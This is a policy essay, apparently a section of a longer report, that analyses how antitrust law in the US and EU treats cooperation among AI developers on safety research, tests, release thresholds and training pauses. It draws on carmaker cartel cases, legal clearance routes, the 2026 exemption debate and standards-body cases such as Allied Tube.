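| Share safety research | Products, prices, training and release dates | Rule of reason | Exchanging commercial plans, or shutting out rivals |
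| Use common tests | What to do about the results | Rule of reason | Using the test to exclude rivals, or agreeing not to exceed it |
| Hold back models above a danger threshold | Training, and releases below the threshold | Uncertain, with a serious risk of the per se rule | A failure by one developer that also stops the others |
| Pause training together | Prices and sales of existing models | Probably the per se rule | A long or open-ended pause that covers harmless work |

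**Sharing safety research.** Joint research expands what companies can do and leaves them free to compete using the results. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they tested only models already on the market, perhaps because they feared legal trouble over unreleased ones. A rival that tests an unreleased model can learn what its developer plans to release and roughly when. Developers can reduce that risk by giving access to a separate team of testers who may not talk to product staff, and by leaving prices and release dates out of their reports.

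Sharing information can violate antitrust law even when nobody fixes a price. ProMarket raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies share technical data and can use a powerful AI model to secure their systems. It adds that keeping the model from outsiders could count as an illegal boycott. That is possible, but courts usually treat such an exclusion as illegal per se only if the group controls something rivals need to compete. There may also be a good reason to limit access to a model that can find security holes. Publishing a rule for admitting new members would resolve much of the concern about a boycott.

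**Using common tests.** Hovenkamp finds that courts defer heavily to genuine safety standards. In what he treats as the leading case, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators challenged the National Sanitation Foundation after it rejected his design. The court required him to show either that the foundation had treated him differently from his competitors or that its conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked in comments to the federal agencies that joint AI safety testing be judged under the rule of reason.

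Courts have been stricter when an industry punishes products that haven't passed its test. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater maker accused gas companies of refusing to supply gas for its heater because it lacked their association's seal of approval. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead without requiring the maker to show harm to the wider public. A group of AI developers could face a similar claim if cloud companies among them refused to host any model that had not passed the group's test. It would be safer to publish the results and let each customer and cloud company decide for itself. Manipulating votes on the content of a standard is a separate danger.

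**Holding back models above a danger threshold.** Suppose developers agree not to release any model that gives a beginner usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The agreement limits what they sell, and courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without considering the reasons for them. But it covers only one hazard and leaves the developers free to compete on everything else. Hovenkamp thinks members of a properly run standards organisation may agree not to use or deploy a product the organisation has identified as unsafe. Felstead is more cautious. His 2025 paper analyses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which an auditor tests every developer's models. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

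In Felstead's view, an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. Their argument is weaker because one company's failed test holds back another company's product. Developers could avoid this by promising only to withhold their own failing models. That would lower the legal risk but let rivals overtake whichever developer failed first, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve. A threshold should therefore name a specific capability and apply the same test to everyone, and a developer should be able to release the model as soon as it has removed the capability.

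A joint pause in training is the hardest agreement to defend because it stops research that would produce better models and yields no joint product. Felstead's 2025 paper and his June 2026 article both say that a formal contract to pause risks condemnation under the per se rule. The 2025 paper treats the choice between that rule and the rule of reason as the main obstacle, and compares a pause run by a common auditor to a sports league, whose teams cannot play without shared rules. But the 2026 article cites the engineers' case and warns that a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit even under the rule of reason.

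The later article is more convincing. Football teams cannot sell a match without agreeing on the rules, whereas developers can build and sell models without pausing together. The 2026 article also raises a problem missing from the earlier discussion. A reliable pause needs written commitments, notices to the other developers, inspections and penalties for cheating, and each of these would help a plaintiff prove the agreement and its terms. Developers could make the agreement vaguer to protect themselves in court, but then none of them could be sure that the others had stopped. That matters because, in Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieved far less than a common limit.

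### How carmakers held back cleaner cars

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust action over technical cooperation on pollution, even though sharing research and using common technical standards look safe in the abstract.

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls, as Pop History Dig recounts. A 1955 agreement let the companies use one another's patents on pollution control devices for free. This spread good ideas, but it also meant that a company that invented a better device would gain no lead over the others. The government alleged that they later agreed on when to install the devices. The companies had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside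 suppliers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models, and the carmakers then had their own ready in time.

The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial, a fine or an admission of guilt. The case is therefore weak evidence of what they did, and no court ruled on whether it was illegal, but the settlement terms are still useful. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982) summarises them as a ban on sharing confidential emissions technology and on presenting a united front to regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later relaxed them and expressly allowed lawful joint research. It kept the ban on agreements to delay installation and on agreements not to file separate statements with the agencies that set emission and safety standards.

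That last ban directly protected the capacity to govern. If every carmaker tells a regulator that a device is years away, no one inside the industry is left to contradict the claim. Any agreement among AI developers should leave each one free to tell the authorities, on its own and without notice to the others, what it can do and how soon. The patent agreement also illustrates a second risk, that if developers share all safety work immediately and for free, none of them gains much by doing it better than the rest. They could share findings about dangers immediately and still compete on the products that address those dangers.

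The European case concerned AdBlue, a urea solution that diesel cars can inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that injects more can clean its exhaust better but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. The European Commission found that they had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and had reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed.

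In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. All three admitted taking part. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests, so companies can break competition law by agreeing to do no more than another law requires.

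The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation. They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop a software platform for dosing it. This made the cars easier to refill and the equipment cheaper to develop, without determining how clean any car would be. The same distinction can apply to a common AI test. Developers may agree on how to measure whether a model resists misuse, but not on how far any of them will try to exceed the pass mark.

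### The European test

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between EU countries and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its list of examples includes agreements that limit production or technical development. An agreement restricts competition "by object" when its nature makes harm so likely that the Commission need not prove any effects. That resembles the American per se rule, with one important difference. In Europe, companies can still try to justify even an agreement of this kind under Article 101(3), by showing that it meets four conditions:

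- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit;
- it does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

European judges have also been more willing to weigh public aims. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. A court following that approach would at least have considered the American engineers' argument. In 2023, however, the Court of Justice confirmed that this reasoning does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object. Developers that paused together might therefore have to rely on Article 101(3) alone.

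Antitrust law permits joint safety research most readily. A 2023 EU regulation, which Felstead quotes in his 2025 paper, treats joint research as most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. It automatically exempts many such agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI developers together may well exceed that share. Their agreement could still be legal, but it would need an individual assessment.

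The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, including on standards. Under the guidelines, a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and every company can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A common set of AI tests could meet these conditions, but this would be harder if only the four or five largest developers could take part, or if a test relied on one member's secret data.

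The same guidelines offer a separate safe harbour for sustainability standards, which the Commission presumes lawful if they meet certain conditions. The procedure must be open and access fair. Outsiders must remain free to ignore the standard, and members must remain free to exceed it and exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. The standard must also either avoid significantly raising prices or lowering quality, or involve companies with no more than 20% of any affected market. The carmakers' understanding would not have qualified, because it did not leave members free to exceed the standard.

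The guidelines define sustainability broadly, with examples that include cutting pollution, protecting human rights and building resilient infrastructure, but not AI safety. Developers could reasonably argue that preventing an AI-driven attack on power grids also counts, though no decision confirms this. Even if the Commission agreed, a rule against releasing certain models would probably fall outside the safe harbour, because the leading developers have too much of the market and customers would lose access to better products. The agreement would then have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

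A joint pause would have a better chance there than under American law. The guidelines count benefits to society if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the customers in the market, and preventing a catastrophe would benefit customers along with everyone else. They also treat an industry-wide agreement as leaving enough competition if the companies still compete hard on at least one important matter, such as price. A temporary loss of competition is acceptable too, if it does not affect competition afterwards. A three-month pause on one kind of training that left prices and existing products alone could meet these conditions, but an open-ended pause that kept the current leaders in place could not.

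The developers would still have to prove that the pause reduces the risk enough to compensate their customers for slower progress, and that nothing milder would work. That is difficult for a danger that has never occurred and whose probability they dispute. Since 2004, companies have also had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, without clearing it with the Commission first. If they judge wrongly, the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. A European court's approval would not protect the developers in the United States, where the same pause could be illegal per se.

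## Choosing a legal route for cooperation

Developers that want to work together in the United States can go ahead without asking anyone, or they can reduce their antitrust risk before they start. To reduce it, they can follow published guidelines, ask the Justice Department to review a plan, notify the government of a joint venture, join an agreement under a national defence law or persuade Congress to exempt them.

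| Route | Protection | Who supervises | Time needed | How companies or officials could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without clearance | None beyond the ordinary law | Nobody, until someone investigates or sues | None | Presenting a commercial agreement as a safety agreement |
| Agency guidelines | Federal agencies are unlikely to sue over conduct that fits; states and customers still can | The companies' own lawyers | Months or years to write, then none | Reading general wording generously |
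| Business review letter | The Justice Department states that it does not intend to sue; states and customers still can | The Justice Department | Often months, but about a week in the pandemic | Leaving awkward facts out of the request, or favouring companies close to the government |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Single instead of triple damages | Two agencies receive the notice but do not approve the venture | Days or weeks | Describing the venture so vaguely that it covers almost anything |
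| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | A sponsoring agency, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | About three months in 2020 | Using an emergency to organise the industry around its leaders |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress grants | Whoever the statute names | Usually a year or more | Sheltering a cartel behind broad wording |

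Only the Defense Production Act and a statutory exemption can defeat a customer's lawsuit outright. None of the six routes requires developers to take part, so a developer that prefers to race can still do so while the others hold back.

### Acting without clearance

Much cooperation already happens this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helps its members share information about safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to it, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not. Each company's lawyers decide what its staff may discuss, and they have more to lose by approving an illegal conversation than by forbidding a harmless one.

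Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this caution blocks urgent work. Its main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers had distilled their models on an industrial scale. Each company sees only part of the activity. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that members had been wary of even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

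Antitrust law is probably not the only thing keeping the companies apart. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part, and a company that would rather not help a competitor can cite legal advice that outsiders never see. Some of the legal risk also depends on what the companies do with the information they share. They could tell each other which network addresses and patterns of use look suspicious without revealing prices or plans. An agreement to bar the same customers would look more like a boycott. Letting each company decide for itself whom to bar would keep most of the benefit at much lower risk.

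### Guidelines, and the gap since 2024

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described two "safety zones". The agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se. The leading AI developers together would have exceeded the 20% limit and might have struggled to name three comparable rivals. Smaller groups had more to gain from the zones, but the guidelines also helped larger companies predict how officials would reason.

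In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, saying that the guidelines no longer reflected current case law and technology. The FTC's commissioners voted three to two for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman the following month, voted against it.

The agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidelines in February 2026. The original comment period ran from 23 February to 24 April (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). Just Security lists several respondents that asked for guidance on AI security, including the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute. Their different political traditions suggest that the request is not just an industry campaign.

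While comments were open, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" but did not want companies to break the law on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Company lawyers could not tell from this which exchanges were safe. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security by early August, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still recommending that they issue some.

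General guidelines are slow to write because they have to suit every industry. The agencies could publish a short statement on AI sooner, modelled on the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, without waiting for Congress. In it, they could say that they do not object when developers share security flaws, test methods and incident reports, provided the developers leave out prices and release plans. The statement would not bind a state attorney general or a customer, but it would answer the question that company lawyers face most often.

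### A letter from the Justice Department

A company with a specific plan can ask the antitrust division for a business review letter by describing the plan in writing and answering the division's questions. The division may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it will not give a view. The procedure covers only conduct that has not started. A favourable letter is reliable only if the facts the company supplied are accurate, and the division can change its position later. The division normally publishes both the request and the reply, so rivals and customers can see what the company promised. The FTC offers a similar service through advisory opinions.

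Just Security objects that both procedures often take months. They were faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. On 4 April the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to find and deliver protective equipment with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The distributors had promised not to use the arrangement to raise prices or cut output. In July the department let six drug companies, which promised not to discuss prices, share information about their factories and raw materials so that they could prepare to make antibody treatments before anyone knew which would work.

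These letters are good evidence that officials can work quickly, but weaker evidence that they would approve a slowdown. The distributors and drug companies wanted to supply more of something the public urgently needed. Developers that agree to delay a model would supply less, so officials approving the delay would have to explain why the agreement does not restrict output.

Letters suit joint projects with clear limits. Madhavi Singh, who raised the antitrust concerns about Project Glasswing in ProMarket, recommends one for that project. A letter could limit how long the project's members keep exclusive access to Anthropic's model and stop them from using it to improve their commercial products. It could also prevent the group's recommended practices from becoming a barrier to outsiders. Singh acknowledges that a favourable letter would not rule out a later case, though it would make one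 much less likely.

The weakness of relying on letters from the Justice Department's antitrust division is that political appointees could control them, rewarding developers that please the government and keeping others waiting. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the division in mid-2026 without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate. Publishing the letters makes favouritism easier to spot, but there is little to publish when a company never receives an answer. A fixed deadline for answering, with written reasons for any refusal, would help.

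### Notifying a joint venture

In 1984 Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and in 1993 it extended the law from research to production. The act tells courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Members that also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement limit the damages they might owe. If a court later found that a venture caused $100 million of harm, a winning plaintiff could ordinarily collect $300 million plus legal costs, but only $100 million plus interest and legal costs if the members had notified the agencies.

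The agencies publish a notice naming the members and the venture's purpose, but they do not approve the venture. Both the agencies and customers may still sue. The lower damages apply only to conduct the notice covers, which tempts companies to describe their plans broadly. The agencies could discourage this by asking for more detail when a notice could describe almost any cooperation between its members.

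A joint laboratory that develops tests for dangerous capabilities would fit this law well, but a training pause would not. The statute excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's own results. It also excludes most agreements about how members market their other products.

Developers could sign one agreement in advance that covers a defined set of security exchanges, notify the agencies once and rely on it whenever a problem appears. Just Security is therefore too pessimistic in doubting that notification would help much even with ordinary safety work. Its reason is that researchers who find an urgent problem do not first negotiate a contract, but under this arrangement the contract would already exist. Developers would still need lawyers to write the agreement, which is easier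 for Google than for a start-up, so a public template would be useful.

### A supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. The sponsoring agency and the two antitrust authorities then monitor how the companies carry it out. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

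Companies that prove they followed the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, unless they acted to evade antitrust law. FEMA used this route during the pandemic for companies that made and distributed medical supplies. It held a public meeting on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August.

The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about AI-driven attacks on power grids might qualify. Such an agreement would give developers far more protection than a review letter and involve officials from the beginning. But the government has mostly used section 708 to secure supplies, such as oil tankers and cargo ships for the military. An agreement to hold back a civilian product would be a new use, and a court might decide it goes beyond what Congress intended.

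The procedure also relies heavily on the president's good faith. A government that wants national champions could invite the leading developers to divide up work and call the arrangement a defence measure. The attorney general's finding is meant to prevent this, but the attorney general serves the same president. Independent experts should therefore check the claimed danger before the talks begin, and smaller developers should take part in the talks.

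### What Congress could exempt

An exemption can cover whatever Congress chooses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies when they exchanged information about attacks or helped each other respond. Just Security suggests that the Act may have changed the limits of the law only a little but made them much clearer. The Act came 20 months after the agencies' statement on the same subject, and it does not cover most of the dangers that now worry frontier developers.

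On 23 July 2026 two senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two members of the House. Just Security's account of the bill comes from supporters, who had drafted a proposal of their own and advised the sponsors' offices. The bill lists six kinds of danger:

- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including distillation, where it significantly threatens national security;
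- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak security that lets intruders create one of these dangers, or that one of the four countries exploits.

Developers could share information about these dangers and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model, if they told the Justice Department beforehand. That goes well beyond the 2015 law, which did not let companies coordinate when to sell their products.

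The supporters give two reasons for including delays. First, limiting a new model to trusted users makes it harder to distil, but the limit does little if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone. Second, developers might want to give the government more than the 30 days of pre-release access requested under an executive order, but each would fear falling behind rivals if it did so alone. The second reason is weaker because if the government wants 90 days of access, it can ask Congress to require that from every developer, and then they don't need an agreement.

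A developer that relied on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger. It would need internal controls on how staff use what they learn from rivals. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay that breaks antitrust law, or one that developers had arranged in good faith but that was likely to make the danger worse.

Just Security's conclusion that abuse is highly unlikely is too confident, because the department has to find out whether a delay is justified and the companies that want the delay hold most of the evidence. The single-purpose requirement is a real safeguard, since a developer that also hoped to protect its sales would lose its defence. But every delay affects sales, so cautious lawyers may still refuse to rely on the bill. A limit on the length of any delay, which a judge can easily check, would make the exemption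 safer and more useful.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Schiff and Banks's bill attracted little attention until Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least make them possible. Even if it took no part, he wrote, it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". No American agency can waive the Sherman Act, however. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but customers still could unless Congress took away that right.

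Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. His position and Amodei's, both quoted by Huamani, are closer than they look. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in each company's work, much of which a company can do alone. Amodei's plan also included joint limits on speed, which carry serious legal risk. Altman was right that developers could start with evaluators, tests and shared research, but he did not show that they could safely agree on a pause.

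Three days later, FTC chairman Ferguson answered at Georgetown University that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect their position, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious". In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) called the comments the first public sign of the Trump administration's view, although Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

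Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. An exemption could let the leading developers design a standard among themselves, and the government would then impose it on everyone else through regulation. But his objection applies only to a particular kind of law. A rule that covers only the largest developers raises no barrier for a small one, and an exemption for exchanging security flaws does not let anyone write a standard. His argument supports keeping the exemption narrow and letting outsiders help write the regulation, but it does not show that either request is a trick.

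A senior American official was less hostile. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Congress had considered an exemption before Amodei asked for one. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress passes that bill every year, so legislators often attach measures that might fail on their own. This method is quick but gives the public little chance to examine the wording. In mid-November, experts were still debating whether Congress should grant any exemption.

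On 18 September, consumers sued the leading developers in a federal court in northern California, in a case called *Buist v. Anthropic*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. As Huamani explains, they allege that a coordinated slowdown harms subscribers by giving them less for their money.

The plaintiffs face at least three difficulties. First, they need facts that suggest an agreement, and four executives may publicly praise the same idea without having promised each other anything. Second, Amodei asked the government for permission in his essay, and the Supreme Court has long held that competitors may jointly petition the government, even for a law that would restrict competition. Third, subscribers who want damages must show how much better their service would have been without the alleged agreement, which is hard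 to estimate for models that nobody has built.

A signed agreement to pause would remove the first difficulty and reduce the second, because a contract between companies is not a petition. Developers can therefore learn more from the suit about the risk of signing such an agreement than about whether their most recent step was legal. The suit also shows the limits of the milder routes, since a review letter would not have stopped these plaintiffs from suing and notification of a joint venture would not have covered a general slowdown.

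Hanley and Rao rejected the exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published on 7 October, and proposed an interim structure for safety talks until there was "real leadership" in Washington. Talks can begin under existing law. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Some of these talks could take place in an official setting, at an information-sharing centre for AI security planned under the Department of Homeland Security. But a structure for talks cannot protect an agreement to delay products, so it replaces only part of what Amodei asked for.

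The administration's language hardened in October, when it called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360 reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. If that is accurate, the request had grown considerably, and the administration's suspicion was easier to justify.

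In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, published on 17 November, the most common answer was that developers needed no exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several experts recommended business review letters, and one asked for prompt replies. Another expert wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public by themselves. At least one would accept either guidance or an exemption for explicit coordination. The survey gives no counts and does not name the experts, so it is only a rough indication of professional opinion.

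One expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. The 2024 withdrawal shows the drawback of that flexibility, and guidance also cannot stop a suit like *Buist*. The experts are still right to favour guidance for most joint safety work, because the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly need officials to confirm it. Only coordinated delays need more than guidance. For these, a law that binds every developer would be better than an exemption because it would not depend on the least cautious developer agreeing. An exemption is worth considering for short delays that cannot wait for such a law.

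### Terms for a defensible exemption

The statute should start by defining the conduct it permits, because motives are hard to verify. It could allow developers to exchange technical information about a listed danger, test each other's models for it and hold back a model that fails a stated test. A general permission to cooperate "for safety" would cover almost anything. The statute should also set a time limit on holding back a model, for example 60 days with one extension if an independent evaluator confirms that the danger remains. Research unrelated to the danger should continue, and every developer should be free to leave the agreement.

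Developers should record what they discuss and agree, send the full record to the regulator within days, and publish a shorter version giving the members' names, the danger and the length of any delay. Details that would help an attacker could stay secret until the companies had fixed the problem. A start-up could learn from the public version that its larger rivals are meeting and ask to join, while the regulator would get information from the full record that it would otherwise struggle to get. A developer must also remain free to tell the authorities that it disagrees with the rest, as the American carmakers could after their 1969 settlement.

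Drafters should reject Amodei's suggestion that the government need not take part. A government antitrust lawyer should attend every meeting and have the power to end it. A technical expert should also attend to judge whether the claimed danger is plausible. This would cost little and would teach officials a lot about frontier models. Officials who help arrange a delay may later be reluctant to criticise it, so a different office should decide whether to extend it. Just Security's description of the Schiff–Banks bill mentions advance notice of delays but no official at the meetings.

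At meetings covered by the exemption, companies must not discuss prices, costs, customers, marketing plans or pay. Pay is easy to overlook, but in 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff, and AI developers compete for an even smaller group of specialists. Each company should send safety researchers who have no part in setting prices or salaries. A company that discusses a prohibited subject should lose the exemption for the whole meeting, which gives the others a reason to object at once.

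The exemption should also end on a fixed date, perhaps after two years. Congress exempted much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law in 1945 and did not restore the law for health insurers until 2021. Without an end date, critics have to win a vote to remove an exemption, and the companies that benefit only have to block it. With an end date, those companies have to win a vote to keep the exemption. But Congress may not renew a law in time, as happened when the 2015 cybersecurity law lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. A new statute should therefore keep protecting what developers did before it expired, so that nobody hesitates to report a serious flaw in its final month.

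## Using standards bodies to set common requirements

A law can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but somebody has to write the test. A standards body can write it, with customers and officials taking part alongside the leading developers. The body's procedures matter because companies with money at stake have found ways around weak ones.

### From proposal to appeal

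The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private American body whose members include manufacturers, insurers, unions and firefighters. It publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings, and revises it every three years. In *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described how the NFPA adopted changes to the code in 1980. A panel of specialists examined each proposal. If the panel approved it, NFPA members commented, and the panel reconsidered it in light of the comments. The members at the annual meeting then voted. The losing side could appeal to the Standards Council and finally to the NFPA's board.

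Suppose a start-up asks a standards body to adopt a test of whether an AI model gives a beginner usable help in making a pathogen. A committee of developers, biologists and government testers would draft the method and the pass mark, publish them, answer comments and vote. A developer that thought the committee had ignored its evidence could appeal.

Four safeguards are meant to stop one side from controlling the result:

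- **Openness:** anyone the standard affects can take part. AAMI, which writes standards for medical devices, forbids undue financial barriers and does not make a committee vote depend on belonging to any organisation.
- **Balance:** no single interest may dominate. The NFPA allowed none more than a third of the seats on a panel.
- **Consensus:** the committee needs broad agreement, which is more than a bare majority but less than unanimity, and has to try to resolve objections.
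- **Appeal:** someone other than the committee can review a complaint. *ANSI Essential Requirements* (2015), the rules for American National Standards, gives this right to anyone with a direct and material interest.

Balance is the hardest of these requirements to apply. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that the term has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, sometimes dramatically. In AI, Google and Microsoft develop models, rent out computing power and use AI in their own products, so either could claim a seat as a producer, a supplier or a user. A university laboratory may depend on a developer's grants. An AI standards body should therefore classify members by who pays them, because a committee could otherwise count as balanced while most of its members relied on three or four companies for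 their income.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The NFPA cannot order anyone to follow its electrical code, but by June 1982, 45 of 51 American jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had made it law, according to a survey submitted in the same case. Of these, 26 had adopted it unchanged, and the rest had amended an average of 12 of its 114 articles. Private companies added to the pressure to follow it. Testing laboratories would not normally certify a product that fell outside the code, many contractors would not use such a product, and many insurers would not cover a building that violated the code.

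An AI standard could gain force in the same ways. A government department could limit its purchases to models that have passed a common test. An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital that used an untested model. After an accident, a court could ask why the developer had skipped a test that its competitors ran.

In their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in the electrical case, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission counted 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations and warned that standards can keep innovative products out of a market. No legislature could examine that many standards, which means much depends on who votes inside the standards body.

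### How steel companies outvoted a plastic product

Electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was almost all steel in 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version that bent easily and cost less to install. There were also scientific reasons to worry that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. An NFPA panel first rejected the plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979 after further tests and demonstrations. It still had to pass a vote at the annual meeting in May.

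As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. Members voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because Allied had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

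Indian Head sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The jury accepted that Allied had acted at least partly from a belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but still found that it had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It set damages at $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million. Allied argued that so many states copied the code that influencing it amounted to petitioning the government, which is exempt from antitrust liability.

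The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two. It held that a private body whose voters may profit from excluding a rival is not a legislature, and that following the body's rules is no defence if those rules do not prevent bias. Allied could still lobby state governments and argue its scientific case before the panel. The ruling covered the harm that exclusion from the code caused directly in the market, but not the harm caused by states adopting the code as law.

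Justice White objected in dissent that people who help write safety codes would now face antitrust liability. Allied had made a related argument in the lower court, that companies with a financial interest pay for much of the safety research and that fear of triple damages might keep them from taking part. The concern is fair for a company whose engineers argue in good faith against a competitor's product, but Allied lost because it packed the meeting. An AI developer can largely avoid this liability by sending experts to present evidence rather than people who have been told how to vote.

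A six-month membership requirement for voters would have stopped the steel companies. In 1980 the association let people vote after 30 days' membership. For its June 2026 meeting, voters had to have joined by 25 December 2025, six months earlier, according to NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026). The same rule in 1980 would have closed the list in November 1979, before the panel approved the plastic conduit and before the steel companies met in January to plan their campaign. Without the companies' 230 recruits, the motion to send the proposal back would have failed by 390 votes to 164. Extending the one-third limit from panels to the final vote would not have helped, because the recruits cast only 29% of the 784 votes.

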